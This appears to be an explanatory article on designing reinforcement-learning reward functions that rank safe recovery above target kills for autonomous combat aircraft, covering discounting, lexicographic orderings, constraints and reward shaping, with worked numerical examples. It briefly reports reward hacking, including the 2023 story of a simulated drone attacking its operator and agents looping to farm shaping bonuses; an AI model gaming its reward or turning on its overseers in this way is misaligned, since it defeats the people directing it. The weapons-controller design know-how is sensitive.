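# Ranking recovery above target kills in the reward function of an autonomous aircraft

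## What it means for recovery to outrank a kill

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a formula awards points for the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the software to earn more points. Researchers and aircraft manufacturers use it to train controllers for combat aircraft, mostly in simulation but recently also in flight. Such an aircraft usually has at least two jobs, destroying a target and coming home. If the formula covers both, the points determine which one the controller gives up when they conflict.

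Recovery here means the aircraft's safe return to base and landing. A kill is the destruction of a target, as scored in a simulation or mission. A designer could interpret "recovery comes before kills" in at least three ways, which can make the same aircraft behave differently.

### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the standard terms. An *agent* interacts with an *environment* in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which for an aircraft would include its position, speed and fuel and the location of anything hostile. The agent takes an *action*, such as a change of heading, and receives a *reward*, which is a number and may be negative. The *reward function* is the formula that calculates the reward. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the aircraft observes to what it does.

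Training looks beyond the next reward to the sum of all the rewards still to come. This sum is the *return*, a term that has nothing to do with flying home:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner. With steps of a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 gives the agent a horizon of roughly two seconds. The choice of γ matters for recovery because the landing comes at the end of the flight, so its reward is discounted the most.

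Training aims to maximise the *expected* return, meaning the average over all the ways a flight might turn out. A policy can therefore score well while occasionally losing an aircraft, provided that the points it earns elsewhere make up for the losses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based air combat maneuver decision-making*, call the design of the reward function the core of the whole approach. The reward function is the main way designers build their priorities into the policy.

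The channel is imperfect. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the question of what task a designer has in mind from the question of which reward function conveys that task to the agent. Someone may know exactly what they want and still write down points that reward something else. Murphy uses the usual name for the result, reward hacking: the agent maximises its reward and the user does not get what they wanted. (The best-known military illustration is a 2023 story about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator, which its teller later called a thought experiment.)

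An untrained policy would wreck many aircraft before it learned anything, so engineers train it in simulation first, which can be slow. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, describe a Lockheed Martin team that trained a simulated F-16 for a dogfighting contest. On a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards, the network that chose between tactics needed up to a week of training, and the networks that flew the manoeuvres needed nearly a month. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes a more recent project in which training was much faster, though the tasks differ, so the times are not strictly comparable. Engineers and test-pilot students trained a missile-evasion agent in hours, on billions of simulated missions. They then tested it in a detailed F-16 simulator before flying more than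 100 test points with it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 used as a testbed for autonomy.

Simulators also commonly simplify radar, assume near-perfect communications and match opponents evenly, according to Pierron and Lahire. A more basic gap for recovery is that none of the 22 studies in their table has a return to base or a landing as its task. The tasks are gun and missile combat, interception, strikes, missile evasion and navigation between waypoints. A policy trained only on the fight can learn to survive it, which is part of recovery, but it gets no practice at returning to base or landing.

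### Why recovery matters, and for which aircraft

The most obvious reason to want an aircraft back is its price. The United States lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, which are large remotely piloted drones, in its war with Iran. That was about a quarter of the fleet, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Turan (2026), *US military loses roughly 25% of Reaper drone fleet in Iran war*. The Post put the price of a Reaper at $30 million to $50 million, depending on equipment, and the total loss at more than $1.3 billion. The manufacturer confirmed a lower price of about $16 million to Task & Purpose for *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*. Even at that price, 45 aircraft would be worth about $720 million. Enemy fire did not cause all of these losses, as an unspecified number of Reapers crashed after their operators lost the radio link.

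An aircraft's purchase price understates the loss when nobody can supply a replacement, because the missions it would have flown are lost too. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, told Task & Purpose that there was no plan to replace the Reapers shot down. A crash can also do harm that the price doesn't reflect. An adversary may recover the sensors, radios and software from the wreck, and an aircraft that falls out of control may kill people below, which is a small risk over open sea but a serious one over a city.

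Recovery is not valuable for every aircraft. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), from the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a US military research service, describes a spectrum from expendable aircraft, which their owners intend to lose, to crewed aircraft, which they plan to get back. A one-way attack drone is at the expendable end. It carries a built-in warhead and normally destroys itself in hitting the target, so a safe landing usually means that it did not carry out its mission.

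Aircraft in the middle of the spectrum are called "attritable". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the US military uses the term for aircraft that are routinely reusable but cheap enough for a commander to tolerate putting them at risk. The price range is disputed. In 2020 the Air Force suggested $2 million to $20 million. The House of Representatives later passed a provision that would have capped attritable models of one new type of drone at $10 million, but the Air Force objected and the final law left it out. A House committee has complained that the term remains ambiguous.

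The new type was the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes as a large jet-powered drone that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. The first batch has gone into production, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force is considering everything from cheap attritable designs to "exquisite" ones for the second. Sources disagree about how acceptable it is to lose one. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) describes them as affordable enough to lose, at a unit cost somewhat under $30 million. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner* reports that in 2023 Major General Scott Jobe, then a senior Air Force planner, called it a misconception that they were attritable at all. Jobe expected each aircraft to serve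 for years, and left it to commanders in the field to decide whether a particular task justified a one-way mission.

In Jobe's answer, the mission determines the ranking, and the airframe only influences it. Mark Gunzinger, who directed a study of these aircraft, likewise avoided the word "attritable" because willingness to lose an aircraft depended too much on the scenario. The Strategist's *The big question over fighter-like drones* gives the example of a flight of jamming drones that goes in just ahead of the main force. Even if the enemy shoots down every drone, the operation has succeeded if the main force gets through unharmed.

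Putting recovery first is a choice, and a reasonable commander might reverse it from one day to the next. That is inconvenient for a learned controller, because training sets its priorities weeks or months before anyone knows the mission.

### One decision with three options

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft partway through its mission can go home now, attack one target first, or attack two. Each attack makes the return more dangerous. Every attack produces an immediate kill, so only the aircraft's return is uncertain.

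| Option | Chance of recovery | Kills | Average losses per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home now | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack one target | 0.95 | 1 | 5 |
| Attack two targets | 0.85 | 2 | 15 |

Attacking the second target adds more risk than attacking the first. Going from no attack to one adds four lost aircraft per hundred flights, and going from one to two adds another ten. The cost depends on the aircraft. Trevithick (2026) reports in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* that the MQ-58 Valkyrie, a jet drone, now sells for $6 million to $8 million. At $7 million, the extra risk of attacking the second target costs $0.7 million on average. For a $30 million Reaper, it costs $3 million.

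Reuse matters even if only kills count. Suppose the aircraft faces the same choice on every flight and keeps flying until it is lost. If it always attacks two targets, it lasts an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7 flights, and makes about 13 kills. If it always attacks one, it lasts an average of 20 flights and makes 20 kills. The more cautious policy destroys more targets over the aircraft's life but fewer per flight, so a reward function that scores each flight separately would undervalue it unless the designer gave points for landing to represent the value of later flights.

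### Three meanings of "recovery comes first"

A designer could rank finished flights so that any landing is better than any loss and, within each group, more kills are better. From best to worst, the order is landed with two kills, landed with one, landed with none, lost with two, lost with one, lost with none. This is an *outcome ordering*, and it is probably what most people mean when they say that recovery should outrank a kill.

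Ranking the possible flights does not settle what the aircraft should do, because during a mission it has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Attacking two targets gives a 0.85 chance of the best flight on the list, which neither of the other options can produce. Going home gives the smallest chance of a loss. The list doesn't show how much of one advantage is worth giving up for the other, so a designer can assign points that match its order and the aircraft can still end up attacking both targets.

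A *strict ordering of recovery chances* removes this freedom by comparing options on their chance of recovery and considering kills only to break an exact tie. The aircraft goes home, because 0.99 is more than 0.95. It would still go home if the one-target attack instead offered fifty kills and a 0.9899 chance of recovery. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines such an ordering as one in which the tiniest gain in the higher objective is preferable to a large gain in the lower one. The paper illustrates this with a small map on which some moves carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one square, the best plan gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the plan goes right to collect more reward.

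A designer might instead set a *minimum recovery chance* and then maximize kills. With a minimum of 0.90, going home and attacking one target both qualify, so the aircraft attacks one. (This assumes that it cannot choose between options at random.) With a minimum of 0.80 it attacks both targets, with 0.97 it goes home, and no option meets 0.995. The rule gives no credit for safety above the minimum, so if another way of attacking one target offered a recovery chance of 0.98, the rule would not rank it higher.

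The same three options can therefore lead to three different decisions, each defensible as putting recovery first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) note in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that strictly ordering two rewards is a different kind of problem from maximising one reward under a limit on the other, and that the resulting policies will generally differ. Abel and colleagues draw a similar theoretical distinction among tasks defined as an ordering of trajectories (here, whole flights), an ordering of policies, or a set of acceptable policies. The minimum recovery chance corresponds to the last of these, with the added requirement of maximising kills within the set.

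Of the three, only the strict ordering makes recovery outrank a kill in the ordinary sense of the word. It is also the one an air force is least likely to want during an attack mission, since whoever ordered the attack has already accepted some risk to the aircraft. A minimum recovery chance seems closer to how a commander would think, but someone has to choose the minimum and justify it.

### Where a designer can put the priority

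Once designers have decided what the priority means, they can build it into the system in several ways. They can give each landing and each kill a fixed number of points and add them into a single reward, a *weighted sum*. They can keep the two rewards separate and rank them strictly, in a *lexicographic* ordering, so that kills matter only between policies that tie on recovery. They can train the policy to maximise kills while keeping the expected rate of losses within a limit, which makes the problem a *constrained Markov decision process*. Or they can leave the learned policy unchanged and add *run-time assurance*, separate software that monitors the policy in flight and overrides it when a safety limit is near. AVweb reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the X-62A team has tested safety rules and extra computing hardware for keeping an autonomous aircraft within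 its operators' limits.

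## Theory: points and weights in a single reward

The weighted sum is the most common way to put recovery first because it needs only ordinary reinforcement learning. It is hard to decide how many more points a landing should earn than a kill. A reward function can still produce an aircraft that takes every available risk even if it passes the natural check, which is that a landing earns more points than all the kills the aircraft could make.

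### Scoring the three options

The three options described earlier have recovery chances of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85. We assume that each kill earns 100 points, which the aircraft keeps even if it never gets home, and leave out discounting for now. An option's expected score is its chance of recovery times the points for recovery, plus 100 for each kill.

| Points for recovery | Go home | Attack one target | Attack two targets | Highest score |
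|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 575 | 625 | Attack two |
| 2,000 | 1,980 | 2,000 | 1,900 | Attack one |
| 3,000 | 2,970 | 2,950 | 2,750 | Go home |

With 500 points for recovery, every landed flight scores at least 500 and no lost flight scores more than 200, so the points reproduce the outcome ordering exactly. Any recovery bonus above 200 would do the same. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a proof that, in general, a constant larger than all the secondary reward a trajectory can collect is enough to put finished trajectories in strict order. The aircraft still attacks both targets because it chooses between actions with uncertain outcomes, and a 0.85 chance of a very good flight can have a higher expected score than a 0.99 chance of a fairly good one.

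The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write W for the recovery points, K for the points for a kill, p for the chance of recovery without the attack and q for the chance with it. Attacking scores qW + K and holding off scores pW, so the attack wins when

K > (p − q)W.

A kill is worth taking when its points exceed the recovery points, W, multiplied by the added chance of losing the aircraft. Attacking the first target adds 0.04 to that chance, so it is worthwhile whenever W is below 2,500. Attacking the second adds another 0.10 and is worthwhile only when W is below 1,000. When W is between 1,000 and 2,500, the aircraft attacks the first target and then leaves.

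The ratio K/W is therefore the added risk of losing the aircraft that the designer will accept for one kill. With 100 points for a kill and 2,000 for recovery, it is 5 percentage points. The ratio also implies a price for each kill. If the 2,000 points stand for a $7 million Valkyrie, a kill is worth $350,000, and if they stand for a $30 million Reaper, it is worth $1.5 million. Choosing the points from such a price seems better than raising the reward for recovery until the aircraft looks careful in simulation. But it means accepting that the weighted sum sets an exchange rate between kills and recovery and does not give recovery priority.

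A designer can give 2,000 points for landing the aircraft or take away 2,000 for losing it. Without discounting, and as long as every flight ends in a landing or a loss, the two schemes differ by a constant 2,000 points and rank all the options identically. Discounting can make them lead to opposite decisions.

### How discounting reverses the priority

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the landing is 400 steps away. The landing's points are multiplied by 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so 3,000 points count as about 54 when the aircraft decides. The kills happen at once and keep their full value. With discounting, going home scores 53, attacking one target 151 and attacking two 246. The aircraft therefore attacks both targets, although it would go home for the same 3,000 points without discounting. For going home to score highest, the landing would have to be worth about 139,000 points, which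 is the undiscounted threshold of 2,500 divided by 0.018.

At one step a second, a flight of four hundred steps lasts less than seven minutes. For an hour's flight home, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 13 billion billion points.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, found the same exponential growth in a much more general setting. They derived a penalty for failure large enough to make the best controller avoid failure wherever it can. Their formula contains the factor 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the longest time that can pass between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening. For example, an aircraft without enough fuel to reach any runway can no longer avoid a crash, but the crash may be many minutes away, so discounting shrinks the crash penalty in the earlier decision to burn the fuel.

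Discounting also distorts the choice between routes, even when there is nothing to attack. Suppose one route home takes 400 steps and has a 0.99 chance of landing, while a shortcut takes 300 steps and has a 0.90 chance. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut scores about two and a half times as much, although the aircraft is ten times as likely to be lost. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves more generally that if an episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds, a discounted reward for success favours early success over likely success.

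In the worst case, the agent never reaches its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, and a goal at position 5. A step from position x carries a penalty of x + 1, so walking from 0 to the goal adds up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at position 0 carries a penalty of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total penalty for staying is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 10, while the total for walking is about 11.4, so the best policy is to stay. An aircraft could fail to return for the same reason if its route home became more dangerous along the way and the designer penalized danger at each step.

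### Remedies and what they cost

The cleanest remedy is to set the discount factor to 1. Flights have a finite length, so the total reward stays finite, and Adalat and colleagues show that a single point for success at the end then has an expected value equal to the chance of success. However, according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), neural networks generally learn much more stably with a discount factor below 1, even when the real objective involves no discounting. The undiscounted agent also has no reason to hurry, though for an aircraft a small penalty for time or fuel can fix that.

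One compromise is to set the discount factor very close to 1. In the three-option example, 3,000 points are enough again once the discount factor exceeds about 0.99955. Adalat and colleagues give a general formula in which a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted score within ξ of the true chance of success for an episode of at most H steps. Keeping the error to one percentage point over 400 steps requires a discount factor of about 0.999975. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about language models, proves that a high enough value below 1 always exists for a problem of finite length, and that any finite set of such problems can share one value. The designer still has to find that value, and more of the training difficulty returns as it approaches 1.

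The designer could also score every flight at the same time step. If all episodes last equally long and the only reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's score by the same number and cannot change the ranking. For a mixture of landings and kills, this works only if the designer withholds kill points until the end and scores flights that crash early at the same final step. Otherwise, earlier points still count for more. With only a final reward, the aircraft receives one number after hundreds of actions and little indication of which actions earned it. Adalat and colleagues acknowledge that rewards given only at the end suit long tasks poorly. In their experiments, they replayed recorded episodes from different stages of progress to get more learning out of each one.

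Designers can instead drop the landing reward and penalize a loss when it happens. Suppose the penalty is 3,000 points, the discount factor is 0.99 and any loss comes ten steps after the decision. The penalty then counts as about 2,710 points. Going home scores −27, attacking one target −36 and attacking two −207, so the aircraft goes home. This improves on the landing reward, because combat losses often come soon after the decisions that cause them. But it works only if the delay is short. If the losses came more than about 18 steps after the decision, the aircraft would attack. If they came 300 steps after it, as they might when an attack uses up the fuel for the return, the penalty would count as only 147 points and the aircraft would attack both targets.

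*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) describes a heavier version of the penalty, in which an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives the penalty again at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 100 times the single penalty. The required size still depends on how many steps separate the unsafe action from its result. A penalty for losing the aircraft also gives it no reason to land unless staying airborne eventually counts as a loss. If the simulation stops before the fuel runs out, circling until the end scores as well as landing.

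Georgiev and colleagues consider a more radical change: minimising the average cost per step and giving a bonus each time the agent reaches the goal and starts again. They show that this produces the right route only when the bonus lies within a certain range. If the bonus is too small, the agent may stay in a low-cost loop and never reach the goal. If it is too large, the agent may take a shorter but higher-cost route to collect the bonus more often. For an aircraft, a higher-cost route could easily be more dangerous, so the designer must still choose the size of the bonus carefully.

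### When a weight is large enough

Without discounting, any one finite problem has a large enough weight W to rank recovery above kills. A problem with finitely many situations, actions and steps has finitely many fixed policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation at the same step. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in the chance of recovery between any two of these policies, and let M be the largest possible difference in mission points. Moving to a policy with a lower chance of recovery loses at least Wδ and gains at most M. If W is greater than M/δ, the move always lowers the expected reward, so kills matter only between policies with the same chance of recovery. Choosing between policies at random does not change this, because a random mixture scores the average of the policies in it.

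In the example, M is 200 and δ is 0.04, so any weight above 5,000 is certain to send the aircraft home. The formula gives a higher figure than the true threshold of 2,500 because it combines the largest gain with the smallest risk, and no single option in the example has both.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives essentially this bound for penalties. Its bound is the range of possible rewards per step, times the longest expected episode length, divided by the smallest difference between policies in the chance of a safe ending. Any larger penalty makes the best policy as safe as possible. *ROSARL* also claims that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. A smaller penalty can be enough for particular rewards, as a penalty of 3,000 is in the three-option example, though it may be true that no smaller penalty protects against every set of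 mission rewards within the range.

A weight that puts recovery strictly first in one mission may not do so in another. With 3,000 points for recovery and 100 for a kill, the aircraft will attack a target whenever doing so adds less than one chance in 30 of being lost. With a million points for recovery, it will still attack if the added risk is less than one in 10,000. To rule out the earlier example of fifty kills at a 0.9899 chance of recovery, the designer would need more than 50 million points. For any weight, there is a possible mission in which the aircraft would trade some chance of recovery for more kills. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to the continuity axiom, an assumption that single-number rewards satisfy and strict orderings violate. They accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, but a combat aircraft's environment is neither known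 nor fixed.

Finding δ may be impractical even in a simulator, where the designer can repeat the mission at will. Adalat and colleagues use a standard statistical bound to calculate how precisely a policy's chance of success can be estimated from a given number of simulated episodes. Under that bound, and at 95% confidence, the designer needs about 4,600 flights for each option to distinguish a recovery chance of 0.99 from one of 0.95, and about 740 million to distinguish 0.99 from 0.9899. The bound is conservative, especially for chances close to 1, but the second comparison would take a very large number of flights even under a much sharper bound.

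How much this matters depends on what the designer wants. If a commander would accept up to 5 percentage points of extra risk of losing the aircraft for a kill, then a reward of 2,000 points for recovery and 100 for a kill expresses that preference in every mission, provided there is no discounting and the kills are equally valuable. A fixed weight is inadequate only if the designer wants recovery to take priority every time, however small the difference in risk.

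Setting the penalty far above the threshold is harmless in theory but can cause problems in practice. Massiani and colleagues prove that once a penalty is large enough, increasing it further leaves the best policy unchanged, though their proof is for deterministic systems in which the controller can avoid failure altogether, an easier setting than combat. They warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and a badly conditioned numerical problem, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

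The numerical problem is that a large landing reward magnifies small errors in the network's estimates. If a landing is worth a million points, an error of 0.001 in the estimated chance of recovery changes the score by 1,000 points, as much as ten kills. The aircraft may then choose more or less at random between equally safe options, because the error is larger than the difference in kill points that should decide between them. The exploration problem comes early in training, when the policy crashes often. A huge penalty can teach it to avoid targets before it has found a safe way to attack them.

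Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off in a small grid world. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and on a quarter of its moves the simulator substituted a random action. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.1. The researchers varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5 points. Small penalties produced agents that ended in the lava, and large ones lengthened training. Their own algorithm, which sets the penalty during learning from the gap between the highest and lowest scores the agent currently expects, struck a good balance between safety and training time. When they made the agent's moves more random, the algorithm set a larger penalty. The theory predicts this because the agent's choices then make less difference to its safety and δ shrinks. A grid world is very different from an air war, but the experiment isolates the effect of the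 penalty's size, which would be hard to do in a combat simulation.

### Guiding the aircraft home without changing the ranking

Another drawback of a reward for landing is that an untrained policy almost never lands. It has to land by chance before it can learn that landing is rewarded. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds rewards that guide learning towards the intended result. The obvious choice is a bonus for getting closer to base.

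Suppose the aircraft earns 1 point for every kilometre it moves towards base and loses nothing for moving away. If it flies laps that take it 10 km in and 10 km out again, it collects 10 points per lap. Without discounting, 300 laps are worth as much as a 3,000-point landing, and the aircraft can land afterwards as well. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the standard solution, works through a smaller case. Each step costs an agent 1 point and the goal is worth 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back make a profit of 1 point, so going to and fro for long enough beats arriving. (The simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* rode in circles for much this reason.)

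The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the aircraft is to base. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving towards base earns points and moving away loses them. Over a whole flight, the extra rewards add up to

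[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum is therefore γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a flight can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). That depends only on where the flight started, so it is the same for every policy, including one that flies laps, and cannot change which policy is best.

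Klassen presents the formal proof. It uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s gives values that satisfy the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. Every action in that state loses the same amount, so the best one remains the best. The same subtraction works for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

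This guarantee also means that shaping preserves any mistaken priorities in the original reward. If 3,000 points at a discount factor of 0.99 favour attacking both targets, no potential will make going home the better option, however steeply it rises towards base. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, adding this kind of shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent with different initial estimates of how good each action is. Later experience can correct those estimates.

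The ideal potential is the value of the best policy from each state. Nobody knows this in advance, so designers approximate it, and a good approximation still saves learning time. In one of the original experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the number of steps remaining, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. An aircraft's potential would need to account for fuel as well as distance, since being 50 km from base with full tanks is much better than being there with nearly empty ones.

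Potential-based shaping may bring only a modest gain in complex systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a simulated running humanoid and found that it sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary bonuses, but that its results depended less on how the designer scaled the reward terms. Most successful robotics projects have used ordinary bonuses, which carry no guarantee.

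Small departures from the formula remove the guarantee. If the potential is 1,000 at base and zero at a crash site, and the designer forgets to reset it when the flight ends, the leftover term adds an extra reward for landing. It is also easy to leave out the discount factor. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from a quite different field, warns that plain step-by-step differences cancel exactly only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, an aircraft that gains 10 points by flying 10 km towards base loses only 6.7 if it flies back out 40 steps later.

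Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, trained a simulated drone to slip past enemy aircraft to a target. They describe their distance reward as potential-based, but calculate it as a plain difference in potential despite training with a discount factor of 0.99. Compared with the correct formula, this adds a penalty at every step equal to 1% of the potential lost through distance from the target. It probably did little harm, since the drone's mission was to arrive as quickly as possible. If an aircraft were rewarded 1 point for each kilometre it moved closer to base, the same error would favour returning, but through a penalty whose size nobody had chosen. Over 400 steps spent 100 km from base, the discounted penalty would total about 98 points, nearly the value of a kill.

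## Theory: strict orderings and constraints

In a weighted sum, enough kills can always outweigh a failure to recover the aircraft. Strict orderings and constraints remove this fixed trade-off by keeping recovery and kills as two separate numbers, but they create other problems.

### The strict ordering and the axiom it breaks

Write J₁(π) for the chance of recovery under a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected number of kills. A policy is lexicographically optimal if no policy has a higher J₁ and, among the policies that share this highest value, none has a higher J₂. Skalse and colleagues define this by narrowing down the set of policies. They start with all of them and keep those that satisfy

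max J₁ − J₁(π) ≤ ε.

The solution is the remaining policy with the most kills. The ordering is strict when ε is zero. A positive ε is the slack, or how much chance of recovery the policy may give up to get more kills.

No single reward can express the strict version in every situation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences among gambles amount to maximising the average of one number exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

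- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

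A strict ordering violates continuity because no mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the one in between. Let A be landing with two kills, B landing with no kills and C losing the aircraft. A mixture of A and C is worse than B if it has any chance of C, even one in a million, and better than B if it has none.

Shakerinava and colleagues start from a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still maximise an average, but of a list of numbers compared lexicographically. The theorem leaves open how long the list must be. They add an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. Two numbers are then enough, the chance of avoiding that outcome and the expected reward. The expected reward matters only when the chances are equal.

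On the small map described earlier, the agent plans four moves ahead. A plan with one risky move stays safe with probability 0.9, and a plan with two stays safe with probability 0.81, so no reward can make the second plan better.

The theorem treats all disasters as equally bad, so kills on a flight that ends in a loss have no value, whereas the outcome ordering put "lost with two kills" above "lost with one". Hausner's more general version allows those kills to count. This matters when an aircraft has no chance of getting home, because all its options then tie on recovery. It will attack whatever it can reach if kills on lost flights count, but under Safety First it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

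### The aircraft that never takes off

If the controller in the three-option example may also stay on the ground, and a parked aircraft counts as recovered, then parking has a recovery chance of 1. No flight can match that, so under a strict ordering the aircraft never takes off. The designer could start every episode in the air, but the aircraft would then head home as soon as it could.

The recovery chance depends on distance, fuel, weather and the position of every threat, so exact ties are rare, and rarer still between a neural network's estimates. Kills count only when there is a tie, so they have almost no influence. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the designer cannot trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

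The usual remedy is slack. If the slack is 0.05 and the best recovery chance is 0.99, every option with a recovery chance of at least 0.94 qualifies. Both going home and attacking one target qualify, so the aircraft attacks one. If the aircraft may also stay parked, the best chance is 1, the minimum rises to 0.95, and the one-target attack only just qualifies.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a similar example for an agent that has to obey norms. The agent's three actions have expected violation scores of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Under strict selection, the agent takes the action with a reward of 10, although an expected violation of only 0.2 would earn it 15. With a tolerance of 0.5 it would choose the action worth 15, and with a tolerance of 1 the action worth 20. An expert has to set the tolerance.

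Slack brings back the trade between recovery and kills, but oddly. With a margin of 0.05, the aircraft would give up the full 0.05 of recovery for a single kill but would not give up 0.06 for fifty.

The minimum recovery chance also depends on the best available option. Suppose a new way of attacking two targets has a recovery chance of 0.91. While the aircraft can still go straight home, the minimum is 0.94 and it attacks one target. If bad weather then closes the direct route home, the best remaining chance is 0.95, so the minimum falls to 0.90 and the aircraft attacks two. It takes more risk because it has lost a safe option it was not going to use. With a fixed minimum, losing that option would not change its choice.

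### Learning recovery and kills separately

Skalse and colleagues published two families of algorithms for training with ranked rewards. The value-based one keeps a separate table of estimates for each reward. Q₁(s, a) estimates the recovery score if the aircraft takes action a in state s and then does as well as it can, and Q₂(s, a) does the same for kills. Each step of training works as follows:

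1. With a small probability, the aircraft tries a random action, so that it keeps exploring.
2. Otherwise, it finds the highest Q₁ in its current state and discards every action that falls more than a tolerance τ below it.
3. It filters the remaining actions by Q₂ in the same way and picks at random from those left.
4. It then moves both estimates towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For Q₂, the best next action must be one that passes the recovery filter.

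Without the restriction in the last step, the kill estimates would include future attacks that the priority on recovery is going to forbid.

The algorithm provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The states and actions must be finite. The rewards must be bounded. Either the discount factors are below 1 or every policy eventually ends the episode, so a designer can leave recovery undiscounted if every flight ends. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed while the aircraft keeps trying every action in every state. Finally, τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. (This presumably means the smallest nonzero difference, since otherwise no tolerance would qualify when two actions tied.)

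Skalse and colleagues call the last condition quite strong, because in general nobody can know that difference in advance. How large a weight must be in a single reward depends on much the same unknown, so a designer who keeps two rewards still has to ask how small a difference in risk can be.

They also prove a weaker result that holds for any tolerance τ. The recovery score is at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the shortfall can be up to 5, which is no limit on a probability, since probabilities only range from 0 to 1. The bound is loose because the tolerance applies to each decision separately. Suppose each attack has a 0.04 chance of destroying the aircraft, which otherwise gets home with probability 0.99. Attacking once and then returning has a recovery chance of 0.95, which is within the tolerance. If the aircraft survives,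 it faces the same choice and attacks again. A policy of ten such attacks has a recovery chance of only about 0.66, although no single decision lowered it by more than 0.05. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the tolerance to the whole flight, for example by tracking how much of it the aircraft has already used.

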